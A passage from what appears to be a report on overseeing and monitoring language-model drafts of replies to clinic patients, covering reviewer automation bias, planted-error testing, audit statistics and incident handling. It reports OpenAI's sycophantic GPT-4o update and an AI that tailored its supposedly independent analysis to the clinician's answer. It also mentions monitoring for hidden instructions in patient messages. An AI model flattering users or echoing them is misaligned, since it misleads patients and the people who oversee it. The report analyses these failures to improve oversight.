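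Human review also mostly worked in a randomised trial of an image model for lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. But the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 observations, so a fairer figure is about one in ten. A deployer that quotes a low rate of harm should always check how often the AI was wrong.

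Earlier evidence from many fields shows that adding a person does not guarantee a better result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to do worse than the better partner when making decisions and better when creating content. They also tended to outperform both partners when the person was stronger, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

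The clinic's reviewers decide whether a draft is safe, which resembles the less promising kind of task. But the clinic cares more about rare dangerous errors than about average performance, and a reviewer who scores lower than the AI on average could still catch some of those errors.

### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that human oversight can do harm by giving people false confidence in an algorithm. He examined 41 policies that required or encouraged people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Research suggested that people could not provide this oversight, because they struggled to judge an algorithm's quality and often overrode it in the wrong cases. An agency could then adopt a flawed system and cite the human overseer as a safeguard. When something went wrong,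 the front-line worker could take the blame, even though others had chosen the system.

Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, then submit the justification and the evidence to public review.

The usual reply is that organisations can design review better and measure how well it works. Biro's physicians had no warnings about particular drafts and no feedback on errors they had missed, but a deployer can provide both. Those who make this reply accept much of Green's argument, since it means that a review step deserves no credit until someone has measured it. Measurement also doesn't help unless the deployer acts on the result. A clinic that finds its reviewers catch one in three errors and carries on as before still has the problem Green described. Even excellent review would not settle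 whether a system should be used for a decision such as refusing someone benefits.

Green wrote about government decisions before language models were in wide use. A nurse can usually judge a draft more easily than a caseworker can judge a risk score, because the draft is in plain words and the record is available. His objection therefore applies less to the clinic's replies than to scores and rankings, though Biro's results show that it still applies.

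### Showing sources and reasoning

Showing the relevant leaflet passage beside each claim should make errors quicker to find. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians use such sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer.

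Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. Wrong AI answers were riskier when their citations seemed to support them. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to see answers without sources. Some of the improvement could have come from looking at the question twice. A source can also mislead if it is wrong or if a reader only skims it. At the clinic, an outdated leaflet would appear to support an outdated draft, so the software should show the leaflet's date and the full passage. Sources also don't help reviewers notice advice that the draft leaves out. To catch omissions, the screen needs a short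 checklist for each kind of message, with items such as whether the draft says when to seek emergency care.

Explanations of the AI's reasoning have had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone. Neither a bare diagnosis nor a list of five possible diagnoses had a clear effect. When GPT-4's top suggestion was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning.

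The step-by-step answers were also correct more often than the other two kinds, which may explain some of the gain. The advantage was no longer significant in cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another randomised study, in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased AI recommendations. Deployers therefore have better reason to show reviewers evidence they can check than to show them a persuasive argument.

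A warning about the particular case may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a score based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so the effect of each is unknown. At the clinic, a green light from a grader that overlooks omissions could reassure reviewers about the drafts that need attention.

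### Recording a judgement before seeing the draft

Reviewers who decide before seeing the model's draft can compare it with their own decision. In the *Nature Medicine* study, people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI's recommendation if they saw it before making their own assessment.

A randomised trial of whether clinicians should see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers gave a different result. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who could use it from the start averaged 85%. Those who answered first and then saw its analysis averaged 82%, up from 75% on their initial answers. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, although the group with access from the start scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps.

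The two results can both be right. The AI alone scored about as well as the clinicians who used it, so deferring to it usually worked well. The trial had no planted errors, so it could not show how each group would handle a rare, serious error. For deployers who worry mainly about such errors, having reviewers record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer still seems sensible, but the evidence is not strong.

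Before the software shows a draft, the reviewer could enter how urgent the message is and what the reply must say, without writing a full reply. At 30 seconds per draft, this would add five hours a week for 600 drafts. The clinic could limit this step to messages that mention symptoms or medicines. The reviewer's answers should stay out of the prompt, because Everett and colleagues saw signs that their AI adjusted its supposedly independent analysis to what the clinician had already written.

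Having reviewers decide before they see the model's draft will not help when the draft repeats their own mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI advice reinforced a pathologist's flawed estimate when the two matched. The experiment's researchers call this effect "false confirmation".

### Time, workload and authority

In the same pathology experiment, time pressure unexpectedly weakened false confirmation, so rushed reviewers may not always miss more errors. No study has established a safe number of drafts per hour, so the clinic has to compare its own catch rates on busy and quiet days, and early and late in a shift.

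A clinic that uses a language model to draft replies to patients can at least avoid wasting its reviewers' attention. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The model drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a response, which gave staff more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing a poor draft than they would spend writing a reply. The clinic should therefore let reviewers discard a draft and start again, and should not generate one for a message that only says thank you.

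Reviewers' authority to refuse a draft has more support in law than in experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface, but the trials above did not vary whether reviewers had the power to refuse. Rejecting a draft should take no more clicks than approving it, and nobody should rank reviewers by speed. A reviewer who finds the same dangerous fault twice should be able to stop all drafts on that topic until someone fixes the fault.

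Heavy volume can also lead reviewers to hand their work to an AI. McClune recounts a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to grade them. If the clinic's reviewers paste drafts into another chatbot and ask whether they look safe, the clinic will record human checks that never happened.

### Training, second readers and rotation

The physicians in Pakistan were still susceptible to bad advice after general training about AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. The safety report suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance. For the clinic, this would mean showing reviewers faulty drafts from its own tests, including drafts that read well but omit something. There is little evidence that this kind of training helps reviewers catch more errors.

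A second reader helps most if the two readers miss different errors. If each independently caught a third of the errors, together they would miss (2/3)², or 44%. That is 8 of the clinic's 18 errors, compared with 12 for one reader alone. The gain would be smaller if both tended to miss the same errors, which is more likely when the second reader can see the first one's approval.

Tests of AI reviewers provide a rough comparison. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also increase as reviewers are added. A second human reading of all 600 drafts would take another 63 hours a week, so the clinic should reserve it for possible emergencies and changes of medicine.

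Rotating reviewers between tasks might keep them alert, but most experiments last about an hour and provide little evidence about attention after months of reviewing similar drafts. Even if it does not, having different people review the same kind of message in different weeks makes it more likely that someone will catch an error that one reviewer habitually misses.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

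The clinic can measure its catch rate by mixing faulty drafts into the normal queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. Each planted draft must be impossible to send, whatever the reviewer clicks. A safe procedure would be:

1. Clinicians write or choose a faulty draft and record the error and its severity.
2. The software attaches the draft to a fictitious patient with no working contact details, so that nobody can act on a real person's record.
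3. A hidden marker makes the sending program block the message. Staff test this block before each round.
4. After the reviewer decides, the software records the result and then reveals the error.
5. Someone removes the fictitious message from all work lists and statistics.

Staff should know that planted drafts exist, but not when they will appear. The clinic should also promise to use the results to improve the process, not to punish individuals, because frightened reviewers may reject good drafts to protect themselves.

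Reviewing five planted drafts each week would take about half an hour and produce 60 results in 12 weeks. The planted drafts would raise the share of faulty drafts in the queue from 3% to about 3.8%. Planting many more could make reviewers unusually suspicious and inflate the catch rate.

Suppose the reviewers catch 20 of the 60. The observed catch rate is 33%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 23% to 46%. At those rates, reviewers would miss between 10 and 14 of 18 natural errors a week. Catching 80 of 240 would narrow the interval to about 28% to 40%. The figures for individual reviewers are too uncertain to rank anyone. For example, a reviewer who catches 4 of 12 has an interval from 14% to 61%.

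The clinic should report omissions and wrong statements separately. It should also count how often reviewers spoil a good draft, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

### Why planted errors may be easier to find

Someone who plants an error to test reviewers usually changes one fact in a good text, which the rest of the text may then contradict. If a clinician changes "twice a day" to "four times a day" but leaves a sentence about morning and evening doses, an attentive reader will notice. When a model misreads a record, the whole draft can be consistent with the mistake, so the reader may have no contradiction to notice.

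*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests AI reviewers on contradictions planted in research papers. It also had people judge 50 of these insertions, and they rated 34% as not fitting with the neighbouring sentences but only 8% as obviously written by AI.

Omissions have a similar problem. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they mapped in clinical notes appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. A test that uses only the successful removals leaves out the harder cases, in which a related sentence hides the omission.

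Planted errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones, at least for software. One of the researchers' automatic methods flagged 24.6% of notes with a planted omission but 51.7% of real notes with a confirmed one. The real notes lacked more facts, so the method had more chances to flag them. It also raised many more false alarms on real notes. The catch rate on planted errors is therefore a rough guide to the rate on natural ones, and can be higher or lower.

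The clinic can reduce the difference by reusing mistakes that its own system has made, with the patient's details changed. It can also remove an allergy from a fictitious patient's record and have the system write a whole draft from it, so that the error appears naturally. Before using the drafts, it could ask a clinician to try to pick out the ones with planted errors.

### Override rates, time and blind second checks

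The override rate is the share of drafts that reviewers reject or change. If reviewers override 1% of clinical drafts but 3% contain serious errors, they are catching at most a third of the drafts with serious errors. A high override rate is harder to interpret, because reviewers may be changing greetings and commas. The software should prompt reviewers for a reason, with "safety", "accuracy" and "style" as separate choices.

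The time a reviewer spends on each draft can show that they did not read it, but cannot confirm that they checked it. A 150-word reply takes nearly 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so a run of approvals that each took ten seconds is a warning sign. A draft may stay open for ten minutes only because the reviewer took a phone call. The clinic should look at the shortest times as well as the average, because a few long interruptions can distort the average.

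Neither figure shows how many natural errors escape. For that, a second clinician has to check a random sample of the original drafts without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Comparing the two sets of findings gives an estimate of the errors that both missed, by a method that ecologists call capture–recapture:

total errors ≈ (errors found by the first reader × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

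Suppose that in 600 drafts the first reviewers found 6 errors, the second reader found 9, and 3 of these were the same. The estimated total is 6 × 9 / 3 = 18. Together they found 12 different errors, so about 6 remain unfound. The first reviewers caught 3 of the second reader's 9, which suggests a catch rate of one in three. With only 3 shared errors, these estimates are very uncertain. They also assume that the readers miss errors independently. If both find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, the true total is higher than the estimate.

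Patients may be no worse off even when reviewers catch few of the errors in AI drafts. Lijo recommends auditing finished work blind, both with and without AI, and subtracting the error rate without AI from the rate with it. In the clinic's silent trial, 3% (18 in 600) of the replies that staff wrote unaided contained serious errors. If the drafts have the same error rate and reviewers catch a third of the errors without adding new ones, 12 in 600 replies will contain a serious error, a difference of −1 percentage point. The system could therefore reduce harm even with mediocre review, but confirming this requires comparing the replies actually sent.

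The clinic should decide before the first round what it will do if reviewers miss too many planted errors. It might require them to catch at least 90% of planted errors about emergencies, and include enough of these errors to estimate the catch rate with a usefully narrow confidence interval. If reviewers still fall below 90% after the clinic redesigns the review, it should stop using the model to draft replies to those messages and have clinicians write them.

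## Monitoring the system from the first day of use

The invented clinic's error and catch rates describe one system over a few weeks. They may become inaccurate after launch because patients will ask new questions, staff will edit leaflets and prompts, and the provider will change its servers.

The clinic has to start monitoring before launch, because it needs a baseline. If it began auditing only after the first complaint and found serious errors in 4% of clinical drafts, nobody could tell whether the rate had doubled or had always been 4%. The silent trial is a good time to record normal values for the error rate, the length of drafts, the mix of messages and the number of failed requests.

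The clinic also can't investigate a failure that it didn't record. If someone resends the same message a month later, the model may answer differently, and the patient's record or the leaflet may have changed.

### What a trace holds

Suppose a reply wrongly told a patient that she could take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. A trace would let the clinic find out whether the cause was an old leaflet, a missing entry in her record, an edit to the prompt or the model itself.

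OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software, publishes the nearest thing to a standard form for these records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* divides a request into spans, which are timed records of single steps such as a document search or a call to a model. The clinic could combine the project's fields with some of its own:

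| What the clinic records | Field | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's message and other input | `gen_ai.input.messages` | The patient's record was incomplete |
| Prompt version | Clinic's own field | Someone edited the prompt the day before |
| Model requested and model returned | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | An alias now points to a newer model |
| Retrieved documents | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | The search found an outdated leaflet |
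| Tool calls and their results | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | The appointment lookup failed |
| Draft | `gen_ai.output.messages` | The model contradicted a correct leaflet |
| Reviewer's action | Clinic's own field | The reviewer approved the draft in ten seconds |
| Outcome | Clinic's own field | The patient complained or needed urgent care |

The requested model and the responding model have separate fields because a caller can ask for one name and get another. In OpenTelemetry's example, the request is for `gpt-4` and the response comes from `gpt-4-0613`, a snapshot. For each retrieved document, the conventions call for at least an identifier and a relevance score. The clinic should add the document's version, since a leaflet can keep its identifier when someone rewrites it.

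The conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 renamed the provider field, version 1.38 added a way to record evaluation results and version 1.40 added document retrieval. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The clinic should therefore record which version it uses, or a later change of field names could make it hard to connect older records with newer ones.

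### Who can read the traces, and for how long

A complete trace contains a patient's medical questions and parts of her record. By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts, messages and outputs, which are often large and sensitive. With that setting, the clinic would know which model answered and how long it took, but not what the patient asked.

OpenTelemetry offers two other options. Software can put the text in the trace itself, which suits testing with non-sensitive data. Or it can store the text elsewhere and put only a reference in the trace, so that the text and the trace can have different access rules. The clinic should choose the second option. Its engineers could then see timings, versions and error codes, while a few named clinicians could open the text, and the software would log each time they did. Removing names from the traces would not make them anonymous, because a time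 and an unusual symptom may be enough to identify someone.

Keeping text for only a short time protects patients' privacy, but harm from bad advice can take months to appear. The clinic might keep full traces for six months, and those from audits and incidents for longer. Six months is also the minimum the EU's AI Act sets for the logs of high-risk systems. The patient's message and the reply she received probably belong in her medical record. The model's original draft usually doesn't, so the clinic has to keep it separately to tell the model's errors from the reviewer's.

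### Six kinds of monitoring

In March 2026 NIST published NIST AI 800-4, a report on what people find difficult about monitoring AI after launch. For Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. More than 200 people took part, from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil-society groups. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, and two of them sorted the statements from both sources by topic. The result was six categories, shown here with a possible measure for the clinic:

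| Category | Question it answers | Invented clinic measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Serious errors in 100 randomly chosen clinical drafts a week |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Share of drafts that arrive within one minute |
| Human factors | Do people and the system work well together? | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
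| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | Messages containing hidden instructions to the model, and how many get past the filter |
| Compliance | Does its use follow laws and rules? | Medicine replies sent without the required clinician's approval |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects? | Change in waiting times for patients who write in other languages |

Rao and colleagues describe best practices and validated methods for this work as "nascent". One workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others had no reliable answers to check outputs against, or did not know what to do when they found an anomaly. Human factors came up more in the workshop than in the papers, which the researchers think could mean that the subject has been studied too little. The report collects opinions and published work but does not test any method. It can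 help the clinic notice a gap in its plan, but it cannot show which measures would catch a failure.

Research on older medical AI has the same gap. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, called the evidence on specific methods "sparse and heterogeneous". *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, says that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, but gives no figure. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 clinical deployments in which none reported formal clinician oversight after launch, but does not name the review. Deployments that reported no oversight may still have had some, so the finding needs checking against the original review before anyone relies on it.

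### What each signal misses

Complaints cost the clinic nothing to collect, and one complaint can expose a dangerous fault. But complaints are a poor measure of how common errors are, because patients complain only about errors they notice. Surveys have a similar bias. A participant in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

Staff edits provide data every working day, but a falling edit rate can mean either better drafts or less careful review. To find out which, the clinic can compare the edit rate with the share of planted errors that staff catch over the same weeks. If both fall, the clinic has a problem with review.

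A model grader can score every draft on the day the system writes it. Its main use in monitoring is to detect a change in the share of drafts it flags, although a new mix of messages can also change it. Graders often miss omissions, so the share can stay steady even if drafts stop including the right emergency advice. Simpler programs can also check every draft for faults such as an empty reply, an unexpected alphabet or a missing telephone number.

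Input drift can raise the error rate even if nothing in the system changes. Suppose 20% of clinical messages are about new medicines, and the system's error rate is 6% on these and 1% on the rest. The overall rate is 2%. If messages about new medicines grow to 40% of the total, the overall rate rises to 3%.

The clinic can track this by comparing each month's mix of topics, languages and message lengths with the baseline. Banks often use the population stability index for such comparisons:

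PSI = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ/*b*ᵢ)

Here *b*ᵢ is the baseline share of messages in group *i* and *a*ᵢ is the current share. For the change from 20% to 40%, the index is 0.20. By convention, a value above 0.1 is worth investigating and a value above 0.25 is a large shift. The index shows only that the messages have changed, so the clinic still has to score some drafts to find out whether the change matters. It also does not detect changes in topics that the clinic does not count separately.

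An audit sample avoids most of these biases because every draft has the same chance of selection, but it is expensive and small. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* also warns that overall accuracy can hide a decline at one hospital, on one type of device or in one group of patients. If only 5% of clinical messages are in Spanish, a weekly audit of 100 drafts will include about five Spanish drafts, so the clinic needs to audit extra ones and report their results separately.

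### How quickly an audit detects a change

Suppose a clinician scores 100 randomly chosen clinical drafts each week, before reviewers edit them. At three minutes a draft, this takes five hours. The clinic investigates if the sample contains six or more serious errors. With a true error rate of *p*, the chance of an alarm in any week is

P(6 or more) = 1 − Σ C(100, *x*) *p*ˣ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ˣ, summed over *x* from 0 to 5

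where C(100, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* drafts out of 100. At a steady error rate of 2%, chance alone sets off the alarm in about 1.5% of weeks, or roughly once every 15 months. If the rate rises to 6%, the alarm goes off in about 56% of weeks. The chance that it stays silent for three weeks running is then 0.44³, or about 9%, so the clinic has a 91% chance of catching the rise within three weeks.

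An alarm set at five errors would catch the same rise in 72% of weeks but cause a false alarm about every 20 weeks. Frequent false alarms take up staff time and lead people to ignore real ones.

The alarm is much worse at catching small changes. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the alarm goes off in only 21% of weeks and takes 4.7 weeks on average, compared with 1.8 weeks for a rise to 6%. The smaller rise can therefore do more harm in total. If reviewers catch a third of the errors, a rise to 6% lets 16 extra errors a week reach patients, or about 29 before the alarm goes off. A rise to 4% lets through 8 extra errors a week, but about 38 before the alarm goes off.

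A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, helps by carrying evidence over from earlier weeks. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for inspecting manufactured goods. After each audit, the clinic updates a running total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is this week's number of errors and *k* is an allowance halfway between the number the clinic normally expects and the number it wants to detect. To detect a doubling from 2 to 4 errors in 100, *k* is 3. The total never drops below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't cancel out a later problem. Suppose three audits find 4, 5 and 5 errors. None of them reaches six, but the total goes from 1 to 3 to 5. The table compares the simple alarm with two versions of the chart, assuming that the total is at zero when the error rate rises:

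| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 4% | Average time to detect a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more errors in one week | 65 weeks | 4.7 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| CUSUM total of 4 or more | 91 weeks | 4.2 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| CUSUM total of 5 or more | 206 weeks | 5.2 weeks | 2.2 weeks |

With an alarm at 4, the chart causes fewer false alarms than the simple rule and catches the smaller rise sooner. The improvement is modest because 100 drafts a week provide limited information, so auditing more drafts would help more.

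Neither rule works for emergencies. If one in 500 clinical messages describes an emergency, a weekly audit of 100 drafts will include one only about every five weeks. The clinic should also run its 70 dangerous test cases through the live system every week. This would show whether the system had started to handle known dangers differently, but not whether patients had started to describe emergencies in new ways.

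### Monitoring by task or by capability

A larger organisation may use the same model for dozens of tasks, and auditing each one separately would be expensive. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring shared capabilities, such as summarising, translating or extracting information, instead of checking every task on its own.

A hospital might train an older type of medical AI model on its own patients' records to predict sepsis, and would expect the predictions to get worse as patients and treatments changed. A language model was never trained for one clinical task in one population, so the hospital can't assume the same steady decline. The hospital may instead find that the model fails on certain prompts, unusually long records or new medical knowledge, and that the same weakness affects several tasks.

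In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and prepare discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports of omissions from all three tasks, it sees that the omissions happen when the input exceeds a certain length, and it fixes the problem in all three by shortening the input first.

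The statistical benefit of combining tasks depends on whether their error rates rise together. Suppose the hospital audits 100 outputs a week from each of three tasks, and each task normally has a 2% error rate. It can set a separate alarm at 6 errors for each task, or one combined alarm at 11 errors across all 300 outputs. Either plan causes a false alarm in between 4% and 5% of weeks. If all three error rates rise to 4%, the combined alarm goes off in 66% of weeks, and at least one of the separate alarms goes off in 51%. But if one task's error rate rises to 6% and the others stay the same, at least one separate alarm goes off in 57% of weeks, and the combined alarm in 42%. The hospital can use both kinds of alarm, since they rely on the same audits, but it would have to accept more false alarms or raise the thresholds.

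Kellogg and colleagues propose a method but have not tested it. They acknowledge that their list of capabilities is incomplete, that many of the measures still need human scoring and that very high-risk uses need separate monitoring. They leave the alarm thresholds to future work, which would draw on statistical quality control. The invented clinic has one main task, so it gains little from combining audits for now. If it later uses the same model to summarise hospital letters, it should check both tasks whenever it finds a fault in either.

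### What providers' checks missed

Two of the largest AI companies have published accounts of failures that their tests missed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions.

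According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It launched the model on the basis of the test results and user feedback, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

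The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI now treats problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user ratings are good. The clinic could make the same mistake if it judged drafts by patients' ratings, since a reassuring reply may please a patient who needs urgent care.

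In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's computing infrastructure made its Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour the error affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had far more trouble than others.
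- From 25 August, a faulty setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into computer code.
- New code released at about the same time exposed a hidden fault in how the servers picked the most likely next token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints. It began investigating late in the month. Its benchmarks had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company normally tests changes on a small group first, but this also missed the faults. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, making the faults harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality checks continuously on the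 systems that serve customers.

A deployer would have struggled to detect the routing error at its initial rate of 0.8%, which would have affected about 5 of the clinic's 600 weekly clinical drafts. Even if all five had become seriously wrong, the error rate would have risen only from 2% to 2.8%, and the six-error alarm would have gone off in about 6% of weeks. The traces would have shown the usual model name, because the fault was in the servers. But a simple program that checked for unexpected alphabets could have caught the stray Thai characters in the first affected draft.

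Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. LeadDev gives the dates of three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort to make it faster. On 26 March it introduced a fault in how the tool cleared the model's earlier reasoning. The company explained that it had meant to clear this reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour, but the software kept clearing it at every turn (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). On 16 April the company added an instruction limiting some of the model's messages to 25 words, which made the model's code worse.

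Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither staff use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. The company had fixed all three by 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) notes that the changes did not affect the underlying model or the API. A deployer can cause similar problems by changing its own prompts and settings, so it should record the date of every change next to its monitoring charts.

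These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't check most of the details. Still, both companies had far more data and staff than a clinic, and user reports helped reveal the problem in all three cases. The clinic should give patients and staff an easy way to report bad replies, and assign someone to check the reports for patterns each day.

### Launching to a few patients first

After the system passes its tests, the clinic can launch it in stages to limit the damage from any problems the tests missed. The first stage is a silent trial, which many research projects never reach. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an editorial introducing a collection of articles, points out that the work in most of them did not reach silent testing or trials with current patients.

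Next, the clinic could use the system for a random 5% of patients, or about 30 clinical messages a week. It should assign patients rather than individual messages, so that no conversation switches between working with and without the system. A clinician could score all 30 drafts in addition to the normal review. A fault that spoiled one draft in five would almost certainly appear in the first week, since the chance of seeing no bad drafts would be only about 0.1%. But a system that made serious errors in 2% of drafts would produce none in 55% of such weeks, so a clean first week is good evidence only against severe faults.

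The clinic might then move to 25% of patients and finally to all of them, spending at least four weeks at each stage. As with the release limits, it should write the stopping rules before it starts. Its invented rules might be:

- If a reply that missed an emergency reaches a patient, stop all clinical drafts immediately.
- If the audit alarm goes off, do not add patients until a clinician has found the cause.
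- If more than 5% of requests fail for an hour, staff write the replies themselves.
- If urgent messages wait longer than they did before the launch, return to the previous stage.

The clinic has to be able to stop using a faulty version quickly, so it should save each working combination of prompt, settings, documents and model snapshot as a numbered version. Staff can then restore the last good one in a single step, and they should practise doing so before launch. They can restore a model snapshot only while the provider still offers it, and the clinic can't undo changes inside the provider's service.

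At the first launch there is no earlier version to restore, so the fallback is for staff to write replies unaided, which works only if they still can. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that health workers regularly practise important tasks without AI, so that an organisation can switch off a faulty system. The clinic could have each staff member write replies without drafts one morning a week, which would also show whether unaided replies were getting better or worse.

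### Handling an incident

When something goes wrong, staff need to know how serious it is and who decides what to do. The clinic can settle both in advance:

| Level | Invented example | First action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A reply to a patient with chest pain did not mention emergency care | Telephone the patient and switch off clinical drafts | Any clinician on duty |
| Serious | The audit alarm goes off, or two drafts give the same wrong advice about a medicine | Stop drafts on the affected topics and investigate the same day | Senior clinician on duty |
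| Minor | Several drafts give the wrong opening hours | Correct the leaflet and check recent replies | Service manager |

Switching the system off should be easier than switching it back on. Any clinician should be able to stop clinical drafts without asking permission, but only the medical director should approve a restart, after seeing evidence that the fault is gone. An unnecessary stop means a few hours of extra writing, while a delay in stopping a faulty system could injure someone.

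The clinic must then help the people the fault has already affected, because restoring an old leaflet does not help a patient who has followed the wrong one. If the leaflet was wrong for three weeks, staff can search the traces for every draft that used that version, find out which replies went to patients and have a clinician contact the people at risk. They should explain the mistake, correct the medical record and tell patients how to complain or ask for compensation.

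If the clinic, its software supplier and the model's provider each expect another to do this work, it may not get done. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) calls such gaps in clinical AI an "accountability vacuum" and proposes a framework that sets out who monitors a system, investigates incidents, tells patients and arranges redress. Agyei notes that the law does not already impose every duty in the framework. The clinic can name who does each job in its own plan and write the supplier's duties into the contract, including how quickly the supplier must answer questions about a fault.

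The GDPR normally requires an organisation to tell its regulator within 72 hours of discovering a personal data breach, such as a reply containing another patient's details, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires providers to plan and run a monitoring system that collects performance data for as long as the product is in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental-rights law, to the national authorities. Under the text adopted in 2024, providers must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and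 then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

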